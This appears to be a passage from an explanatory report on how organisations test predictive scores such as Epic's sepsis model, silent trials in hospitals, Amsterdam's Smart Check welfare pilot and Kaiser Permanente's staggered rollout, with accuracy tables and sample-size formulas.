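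*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such late scores. The study calculated accuracy with three different cut-off points for 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The last cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

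| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition. Before staff placed any of them, the model predicted sepsis no better than guessing. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input, so its score rose partly because a doctor was already worried.

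The fall to 0.47 probably exaggerates the problem, though, because any model has less information to use early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The method may also have lowered both models' AUCs. It used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the definition after a median of five hours, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had more chances to reach a high score. In hospitals where most patients without sepsis go home within hours, the same method makes the model look better.

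Nobody has published a full breakdown of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's. Timing could account for all of it. With the same patients and the same definition of sepsis, leaving out scores from after sepsis began lowered the AUC by 0.25, and the gap was only 0.13 to 0.20. The definition also matters. Dutta and colleagues cite another team that used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis and found an AUC of 0.83 for the first version, at the top of Epic's range. The two causes are hard to separate because Epic's definition also determined when sepsis began.

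### Results from other hospitals

A score's accuracy at one hospital may not hold at another. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University tested the first version of the Epic sepsis model on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) give the results for each hospital in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%. The model was therefore close to useless at the hospitals that had the most to gain from a warning.

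Patel and colleagues combined published tests of several Epic tools, covering 22 studies and more than 2.3 million patients.

| Epic tool | AUC in outside tests | AUC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 |

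The vendor's figure was close to the average study result for deterioration but far from it for missed appointments, and a buyer could not have predicted this from the company's documents. Results also varied widely between sites, which the averages don't show. The sepsis average comes from only three studies, and two of them cover the same Michigan hospital over overlapping dates, so it counts many stays twice. Removing the duplicates would change the average little, because both Michigan results were close to it.

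Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of these studies had examined its first-generation models. All three sepsis studies did examine first-generation models. The company added that outside researchers had since validated the current model in four health systems, and that it already advises customers to validate and customise its tools locally.

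### The second version

Epic released the new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company also switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Hospitals can now retrain the model on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

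The validation that Epic cites is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026). They examined 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. To compare the sites fairly, they found the threshold for each site at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
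|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its flags were correct. The new version's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. For the patients it caught, the median warning ahead of clinicians was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours.

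The last column of the table makes the results less impressive. Epic advises customers to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having one. A ward would experience these cases as misses, and counting them that way lowers sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% in Oregon and 54% at Emory.

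False alerts also remain a burden, since staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. The sites were already using the new version, so its alerts may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that define sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed the same after the launch and the old version had already been sending alerts.

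The evidence is mixed on whether sepsis scores are less accurate when only those from before clinicians recognised sepsis are counted. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, which fits their results when they stopped at antibiotics or blood cultures. But when they stopped at the first lactate test, the AUC under Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues found a drop of at most 0.02 with a similar cut-off. The two teams may have compared different groups of patients, so a hospital that orders lactate tests early should run this check itself.

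It is also unclear how much local tuning helps. None of the four health systems tested the model without it. Tuttle and colleagues tested an untuned version at a fifth system, and its AUC of 0.86 was in the middle of the range for the tuned versions. Only a test of both versions on the same patients would show whether tuning is worth the effort.

Epic's reply is therefore fair but incomplete. The new model is clearly better, and nobody should judge it by the 2021 result. But the same validation found large differences between sites and recommended that each hospital test the model locally. The reply also does little for patients at hospitals that still run the first version.

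### Sepsis Watch

Some models perform better at new sites. Duke University's hospital system built its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, and a team that included Duke researchers later tested it at a community health system. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960 at four sites, with about 205,000 patients in all. The lowest of these is well above the first Epic model's best result in the nine-hospital study.

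This doesn't prove that Sepsis Watch would beat Epic's current model, because the patients differed and a team with a stake in the model did the testing. The apparent lead is also smaller on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. It was 0.18 to 0.25 for Sepsis Watch, while Dutta and colleagues found 0.24 for Epic's second version under Sepsis-3. This measure depends on how common sepsis is among the patients, so the comparison is loose, but both models probably produce many false alerts for each correct one. A fair comparison would run both models on the same hospital's patients, with the same definition of sepsis and the same time window.

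### What past records can settle

A test on past records is good at detecting a score that ranks people badly, and a hospital can run it without sending any alerts. An AUC of 0.54 on tens of thousands of local hospital stays is reason enough not to launch, provided the outcome labels are sound.

The test can also reveal a wrong threshold. With the new version, a threshold of 35 at MetroHealth gave the same sensitivity as 14 did at Michigan. If MetroHealth had copied Michigan's threshold, its staff would have received many more alerts, most of them false. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity across all visits was 9, and 21% of visits reached it. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best threshold was 18, and 36% of them reached it. A manager can compare these numbers with the number of nurses available before turning on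 the alerts.

Organisations can test settings other than the threshold in the same way. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours to interrupt staff less often. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC for individual alerts fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later ones that would have been correct. Wong and colleagues found that muting cut the number of alerts substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

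Testing a score against past records takes skill more than money. An editorial published with the 2021 study and quoted by Fierce Healthcare argued that health systems should employ data scientists to test models, much as they already pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines. The editorial also raised the concern that more complex models might be too hard for hospitals to test. That concern seems exaggerated for accuracy, since an analyst needs only the scores and the outcomes, and teams at several hospitals have now tested the second version, which is more complex than the first. Finding out why a complex model fails is harder, and hospitals depend on the vendor for that.

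A welfare or tax office can run the same kind of test, but it must audit a random sample of unflagged cases before it can measure sensitivity.

Passing a test on past records is weaker evidence than failing one. Old records are usually more complete than the live data a model receives, so the test can miss faults in the data feeds. The records also don't show how nurses would have responded to alerts they never saw.

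The test also cannot show that patients benefit. According to Dutta and colleagues, only one study has suggested that using Epic's model improves outcomes. It compared deaths from sepsis before and after a hospital introduced the alert, and found 44% lower odds of dying afterwards. But the researchers identified patients from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care does not improve.

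## Running a score silently on live cases

In a silent trial, which researchers also call shadow mode, the software scores live cases as they arrive, but the people deciding those cases never see the results. This shows how the score performs on the data that a ward or office has at the moment of decision. A test on past records can't show that, because those records have had weeks or years to become complete.

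### Setting up the trial

The organisation first freezes the model so that all the results come from the same version. It then chooses what will trigger a score. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software at Stanford's hospitals that can score patients at set intervals or whenever a clinician takes a specific action, such as signing a laboratory order. The trigger determines which people get a score, so the silent run should use the one the organisation plans to use after launch.

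For each case, the software stores the score, the time, an identifier and the input values. A second program later looks up the outcome and adds it to the record. For a score that predicts readmission, the program would check after 30 days whether the patient had come back.

The trial also needs a log of cases that never got a score. Without one, an analyst might calculate sensitivity from the scored cases alone. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software for silent trials of AI that reads tissue slides. Three institutions have used the software, which searches for new cases on a schedule, submits each slide once and records failed jobs.

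Nobody acts on the scores during a silent trial, so it avoids the feedback that distorts accuracy figures after launch. A welfare office would still need to audit a random sample of claims to learn about those it does not normally investigate.

### Faults that past records hide

Corbin and colleagues silently ran 12 models that predict whether a laboratory test will come back abnormal. Over five weeks in early 2023, all 12 had a lower AUC than on past records, by 0.01 to 0.08. The researchers suggest that the AUC fell because some data in the research database were not available live, some fields did not match between the two systems, and the patients had changed. Their trial could not separate these causes.

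In a trial at the University of Michigan's hospital, Ötles, Oh and colleagues spent almost a year running a risk score for *C. difficile*, a gut infection that patients can catch in hospital (*Mind the Performance Gap*, 2021). They later extracted data on the same stays from the research database, where the records were more complete, and scored them again.

| Year of hospital stays | Source of data | AUC |
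|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 |
| 2020–21 | Research database | 0.783 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 0.767 |

The live feed lowered the AUC by 0.016, while the change of year did not lower it. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the comparison showed the team where to look for problems. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once between the live feed and the database. Replacing only the live medication history with the database version raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the trial. The live system also failed to run on 10 of 356 days.

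Some of these mismatches come from ordinary record-keeping. Data took between a day and a week to reach Michigan's research database. Nurses may also enter a vital sign late and backdate it, which makes the measurement look available before the software could have used it. The researchers had identified inpatients in past records by a code that can change during a stay, so for the live trial they had to use the hospital's list of occupied beds instead.

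Past records can include information that wasn't available when the prediction would have been made. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict which tenants facing eviction would become homeless. One of the strongest predictors was whether the computer had filled in a missing age. The county's system overwrote the age field whenever someone used a service that recorded it, so a known age could mean that the person had sought help after the date of the prediction. Running the score on live cases prevents this error, because the later visit has not happened yet.

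A score can also be accurate but come too late to be useful. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends recording when a score first crosses the threshold and comparing this with when clinicians recognised the problem. A silent trial suits this comparison well because clinicians don't see the alerts, so the alerts can't have helped them recognise the problem.

Finally, a silent trial shows how many alerts staff would receive on a night shift. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, Duke University's health innovation institute judges models partly by the number of alerts per shift and the time needed to assess each one. A silent trial can measure the number but not the time, because nobody is assessing the alerts.

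### A kidney model that flagged every scan

A silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto exposed a fault that would have made a model useless for predicting which children with swollen kidneys will need surgery for a blockage. The model reads ultrasound images, and its AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022, *The silent trial*). In the first silent trial, with 523 kidney scans from 150 children, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every scan.

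The team first suspected that the low AUC was due to differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and more often had the blockage on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and this difference affected the model's output even after the same cropping and adjustment. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85.

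The researchers had used the first trial to repair the model, so they needed new cases to test it fairly. They retrained it and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans from 202 children, where the AUC was 0.91. The model caught 97% of the blocked kidneys but also flagged 46% of the others, so it was not ready to replace a doctor's judgement.

The silent phase changed this project but did not end it. Teams have little reason to write up a tool they abandoned, so the published trials probably understate how often a silent phase stops a launch.

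### Two trials in the NHS

Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a model silently for the first six months of 2024. The model uses data from a child's first day on the heart service to predict whether the child will stay longer than three days. Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* that it was right for 77.6% of 1,052 admissions, compared with 88% in an earlier test.

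The error rate nearly doubled on live cases, from 12% to 22%, so the paper's description of the live results as consistent with the earlier ones is too favourable. The model made about 236 wrong predictions, compared with the 126 the hospital would have expected from the earlier test. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. A different mix of short and long stays can't fully explain it either, because the model got worse at recognising both. An accuracy of 78% may still be good enough for planning beds.

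Seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester used a silent trial to decide how to configure software that checks chest X-rays for 124 findings. The software can move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist, but each site must choose which findings should do this. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran it silently on 13,802 X-rays that GPs requested in June and July 2024 (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*).

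| Findings that trigger priority | X-rays given priority | Sensitivity for lung cancer | Estimated false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.8% | 90.8% | 1,365 |
| 32 | 21.6% | 95.9% | 2,855 |
| 41 | 37.9% | 97.3% | 5,100 |

The clinicians chose a list of 32 findings. It would catch about seven more cancers in the two months than the shortest list, but raise 1,490 more false flags. The longest list would catch only two more cancers than the chosen list and raise another 2,245 false flags. The results went into a safety case under DCB0160.

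The silent run directly measured only the share of X-rays given priority. Two months was too short for diagnoses to come in, so the researchers assumed that 1% of the patients had a visible cancer. They took the sensitivity from 1,282 past patients with lung cancer whose radiology report had already noted something abnormal. That figure therefore excludes cancers that the radiologist had overlooked, which may well be harder for the software to detect too. The authors' affiliations also include the vendor. The method is sensible for predicting workload, but it doesn't test sensitivity on live cases.

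### What published trials measure

Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, searched three databases for silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Of the 891 articles they found, 75 qualified. Campanella and colleagues note that these trials came from 16 countries.

The great majority of silent trials reported AUC, positive predictive value and similar statistics. Far fewer checked the scores against a ground truth established in the clinic where the system was running, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. This gap is serious because a trial with live inputs and a poor outcome label repeats the main weakness of a test on past records. The trials also focused less on how staff would use the tool and what patients and staff thought of it.

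The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials, and researchers did not agree on what to call them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate review, found that methods vary and that no standard exists. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov criticised some trials for using measures that were not clinically useful and others for doing the bare minimum.

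An international group called CANAIRI (Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials) is developing guidance on silent trials. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that, besides measuring accuracy, an organisation can use a silent trial to choose thresholds, check data security, see whether the tool fits into daily work, compare results between local groups and involve patients. Melissa McCradden, who leads the group, wants silent trials to become a mandatory step in adopting medical AI.

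The Toronto trial, which McCradden co-authored, comes close to this model. The team found that the software took under a minute per prediction, surveyed families about the use of AI in their child's care, and compared results by sex, ultrasound machine and postcode. The comparison by sex shows how hard it is to test fairness. The software caught all the blocked kidneys in girls, but there were only six such scans, and a perfect result on six is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 61%.

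A legal requirement would achieve little until the guidance exists, because a hospital could comply by running a model for a month and reporting an AUC.

### How long a trial must run

The length depends mainly on how many true cases the organisation needs. If s is the expected sensitivity and m is the acceptable margin of error, the number of true cases for a 95% confidence interval is:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ m²

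For a sensitivity near 80% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246 true cases. At a base rate of 2%, the organisation must score 12,300 cases to find them. An office that handles 500 cases a week needs 25 weeks. The next table gives the number of weeks for other margins and base rates, again at 500 cases a week.

| Margin | True cases needed | Base rate 1% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 10% |
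|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 points | 246 | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 points | 683 | 137 | 69 | 28 | 14 |

Real trials often fall short of these numbers. The Michigan infection trial covered 26,864 stays but only 188 true cases, which would give a margin of error of nearly six percentage points at a sensitivity of 80%. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* describes a silent test of a screening tool for opioid misuse, in which two reviewers read 100 records. The sensitivity was 93%, with a confidence interval from 66% to 99%. An interval that wide implies only about 14 true cases, even though the team had included extra patients with substance use codes.

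A silent run can be too short if its length is planned from past records, because the outcome may be less common in live cases. In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 20.3% of past cases involved deterioration, but only 10.1% of cases in the silent run did. A hospital that needed 246 cases of deterioration would have planned for about 1,200 scans but needed about 2,400.

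Waiting for outcomes adds more time. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a score running silently at Amsterdam's university hospital that estimates the risk of an unplanned admission or death within two years. Repairs also add time. If the office in the example fixes a faulty data field in week 10 and restarts the silent run, it finishes in week 35.

A short trial is still worthwhile, because many faults show up long before the sensitivity estimate is precise. The Toronto team could see that the model was flagging everything without waiting for 246 blocked kidneys. Four weeks at 500 cases a week would reveal missing fields, failed runs and the number of alerts per shift. Once the outcomes are known, those cases would also be enough to estimate a specificity near 90% to within about 1.3 percentage points. An organisation in a hurry can therefore run a silent trial for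 a month, provided it doesn't present the result as proof of the tool's sensitivity.

### Reactions and withheld warnings

A silent trial cannot measure how people respond to a score, however long it runs. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* calls for a separate comparison to find out whether alerts help and how many unnecessary checks they cause.

Running a score silently also raises an ethical problem, because some of the hidden warnings will be right. McCradden calls silent trials low-risk because they leave care unchanged. But *Transforming sepsis management* points out that when the system produces information clinicians could act on, these trials complicate informed consent and equipoise (genuine uncertainty about which option is better for the patient).

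Both views have some support. If the score had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the 25-week trial would hide about 197 correct flags and 1,205 false ones. Staff would not have needed many of the correct flags. In the 2021 test of Epic's first sepsis model, 78% of the flagged patients with sepsis had received antibiotics on time anyway. At that rate, about 43 of the 197 correct flags might have made a difference, and nobody would know beforehand whether that benefit outweighed the harm from the false ones.

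The problem is worse when a flag would bring help. Amsterdam's welfare office also tested its model without consequences for applicants, but a flag there would have meant suspicion, while in Allegheny County it would have meant an offer of rent money. In September 2022 the Allegheny model listed the 100 tenants it ranked at highest risk, while the county kept using its usual waiting list. Within a year, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services, and 17 of those had neither asked for rental assistance nor received it. Vajiac and colleagues present the 17 as evidence of what the model could add, and do not discuss whether someone should have contacted those tenants.

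The county had reasons not to offer money to people on the list. It could help only about 100 people a month, so paying people on the list might have left less for tenants who had applied, and nobody had shown that the payments would keep these people housed. But tests on past data had already suggested that about 20% of the people on such a list would become homeless, compared with 3% of those chosen by an approximation of the waiting list. The county could have checked the live data within weeks and then offered some of the money to people on the list. A long silent run is easier to defend when a false flag can stop an honest person's payments, as with a fraud score, than when it leads to an unneeded offer of help.

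Silent trials vary in how they handle consent and oversight. The ethics board for the opioid study waived consent. The Manchester trusts treated their trial as a service evaluation that needed no formal ethics approval, and did not involve patients because the trial did not affect their care. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a stricter American approach, in which an ethics board reviews the silent stage, decides whether the software is a medical device and requires checks for bias. Whatever the local rules, an organisation can limit the harm from withheld warnings by setting an end date and naming someone outside the care team to review the results partway through. That person needs the authority to end the silent run early if the score is clearly finding people whom staff are missing.

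## Pilots, staged rollouts and controlled trials

Unlike a silent trial, a pilot can show how staff respond to a score and whether the people scored end up better or worse off. How much the organisation learns depends largely on whether staff handle some similar cases without the score. The fullest public record of a staged test comes from Amsterdam, where the live pilot had no such comparison cases.

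### How Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a score for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. At the time, caseworkers did this screening, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. It estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

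Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical details. The journalists obtained the model, and the city ran their tests on data that privacy law stopped it from sharing. The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The developers had dropped age after objections from a council of benefit recipients and advocates, which still wanted the project stopped. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

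The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work. A model trained on such a mix gives ordinary applicants scores that are too high. An analyst can roughly correct for this using odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

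real odds = odds implied by the score × (odds among ordinary cases ÷ odds in the training data)

If half the training cases were positive and the real base rate was 7%, a score of 0.56 would correspond to odds of 1.27 × 0.075, or about 0.096. Only about 9% of applicants who scored just above the threshold would then have been worth investigating. This estimate is rough because nobody knows the true base rate, but Lighthouse Reports also concluded from the pilot results that the threshold was too low.

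The city first tried the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch people, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

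Other measures of fairness gave a different picture. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

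In the last row, Dutch applicants instead fare worse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others in this sample were worth investigating. When groups differ like this, no realistic model can equalise all the measures at once. These rates are far higher than the caseworkers' 7%, so the table can't be used to estimate how many people the model would flag in live use.

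To close the gap, the developers reweighted the training cases. Among cases that merited investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the rest. They did the reverse for the other cases. The model then wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, grew. The Toronto team ran a second consequence-free test after repairing its kidney model, but Lighthouse Reports does not describe an equivalent test of the reweighted model on new applications.

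### The live pilot and its missing comparison

Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model during the live pilot in 2023, but sources differ on the dates. Lighthouse Reports puts the pilot between June and August, and Openresearch.amsterdam, a local research platform, between April and August. The tool's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July.

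Investigations rose, and the chance that one would find a problem barely changed, according to Lighthouse Reports. The bias now ran in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to get a wrong flag, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot that November, and the city council backed the decision the following April. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final shelving to autumn 2024.)

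Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, reporting that the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The pilot could not settle the disagreement because Smart Check had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. The city could compare the model with caseworkers' screening in earlier months, but not with how they would have screened the same applications.

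The Pulitzer Center's article says that a human reviewed each application at the same time. The Algorithm Register describes a narrower check: an enforcement employee looked at the applications the model had flagged and decided whether they needed investigating. Such a check can reveal wrong flags, but it can't show which applications a caseworker would have picked without the model.

The city couldn't tell why investigations rose. The threshold may have been too low, or more applications may have had problems that summer. It also couldn't tell whether the model was less fair than its staff. In the earlier test, caseworkers had also been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, the same pattern as in the pilot.

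Some of the bias may have been due to chance. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men. Women would then be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, the city would need about 7,000 applications. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted around 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought the total to between 5,400 and 8,000 applications.

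Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No pilot, however large, could provide that certainty, and the caseworkers would have failed the same test. A more useful rule would be to stop if the score's wrong flags were spread more unevenly across groups than the caseworkers' by more than a set amount. Stopping was still reasonable, since the city had no clear evidence that the score helped. But it meant going back to a process that the city had analysed and found to be biased. The register entry still includes the claim that the model judges applications better than staff do.

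The city could have fixed most of this with little extra effort by sending a random half of the applications to Smart Check and the rest to caseworkers. If caseworkers had flagged 7% of their 800 applications and the model 12% of its 800, the confidence interval for the difference would have been 2 to 8 percentage points, enough to show that the model increased investigations. Investigators could have handled the flagged applications without knowing whether a caseworker or the model had flagged them, and also checked a random sample of unflagged applications from each group.

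### Designs that keep a comparison

Many organisations already introduce a score one site at a time because they have only one team to train staff and connect the software. The sites still waiting can serve as a comparison group. In this invented example, three hospitals adopt a score one quarter apart. The death rate among high-risk patients is falling by one percentage point a quarter anyway, and the score lowers it by a further two. An asterisk marks quarters in which the hospital uses the score.

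| Hospital | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 17%* | 16%* | 15%* |
| B | 20% | 19% | 16%* | 15%* |
| C | 20% | 19% | 18% | 15%* |

If hospital A compares its own results before and after adoption, it finds an average fall of four points, which is twice the score's true effect. Comparing hospitals that have adopted the score with those still waiting in the same quarter gives the correct figure of two points, in both the second and third quarters. By the fourth quarter every hospital has adopted the score, so that quarter's results can't separate its effect from the trend.

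Managers tend to start with the most enthusiastic or best-staffed sites, which might have improved faster anyway. A stepped-wedge trial instead randomises the order in which sites start. The design suits organisations that have already decided to introduce a score everywhere, since every site eventually gets it. *Dynamic Electronic Tracking and Escalation to reduce Critical care Transfers (DETECT)* is a protocol for a stepped-wedge study of electronic monitoring for children in hospital. Deaths are too rare among these children to be a practical measure, so the protocol uses critical deterioration events, which are linked to a 13-fold higher risk of death.

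An organisation can also randomise wards or offices for the whole trial, or randomise individual cases. Randomising cases needs the smallest sample, because patients on one ward tend to resemble each other and share the same staff. If m is the average number of patients per ward and ρ measures how alike they are (from 0 to 1), the effective sample is:

effective sample = patients ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

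With 60,000 patients on 74 wards, the average number of patients per ward (m) is about 811. If the intracluster correlation (ρ) is 0.001, the trial is about as precise as one that randomised 33,000 patients individually. If ρ is 0.01, that number falls to about 6,600.

When a trial randomises patients, the same nurse looks after both groups. A nurse who gets alerts about some patients may start watching the others more closely, which makes the score look less useful than it is. This problem matters less in a welfare office, where the score only determines which file goes to an investigator.

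| Design | What it can show | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| All sites switch at once | Workload and the share of flags that prove wrong | Any other change at the same time |
| Staggered rollout in an order chosen by managers | Results with and without the score in the same months | That early sites would have improved faster anyway |
| Stepped-wedge trial | The same, with a lottery to make early and late sites alike on average | Chance differences if there are few sites, and errors in estimating the trend |
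| Randomised wards or offices | The effect on a whole team's work | Chance differences between a small number of units |
| Randomised cases | The effect on individual cases | Staff treating unscored cases differently because of the scored ones |

An organisation that doesn't randomise can still estimate the effect of alerts by comparing patients who score just above the alert threshold with those who score just below it. The two groups are much alike, but only the first sets off alerts. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study Epic's deterioration score in four units of one hospital. The method doesn't withhold alerts from anyone who would otherwise get one. But it measures the effect only for patients near the threshold, and patients with the highest scores may benefit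 more or less.

### Kaiser Permanente's staggered rollout

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, introduced a score called the Advance Alert Monitor at its 21 hospitals in northern California. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) reports the results. Every hour, the model estimates the chance that a patient on an ordinary ward will die there or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. Its AUC is 0.82. The alert threshold is a risk of 8%, which gives a sensitivity of 49% and about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

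A pilot at two hospitals began in November 2013. Ward staff there could see the scores on a dashboard, which updated every six hours. For the other 19 hospitals, Kaiser changed the process to protect ward staff from alarm fatigue. A specially trained nurse at a remote site received each alert, checked the patient's records and phoned the hospital's rapid-response nurse, who had no regular patients. That nurse assessed the patient and contacted the doctor. The remote nurse then followed up to make sure staff had completed the agreed steps. Because the process had changed so much, the main analysis leaves out the two pilot hospitals.

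The 19 hospitals started between August 2016 and January 2019. A lottery set the order of the three where the researchers expected the most deaths and transfers. Geography and the availability of training teams determined the order of the rest, so this was mostly a staggered rollout rather than a stepped-wedge trial. The researchers used stored records to work out when each patient at a waiting hospital would have set off an alert. This let them compare patients who had reached the same threshold, with or without a response. They adjusted for the trend over time, differences between hospitals, and how ill patients were.

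| Patients who reached the threshold | Score in use | Score not yet in use |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Average stay among survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |

After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower where the score was in use (confidence interval 10% to 22%). Escobar reports an absolute difference of 3.8 percentage points, or one death avoided for every 26 patients who reached the threshold. Among all eligible patients, that is three deaths avoided per 1,000. Escobar also reports 520 deaths avoided a year, but three per 1,000 of the roughly 153,000 annual hospital stays cited in the paper would be about 460.

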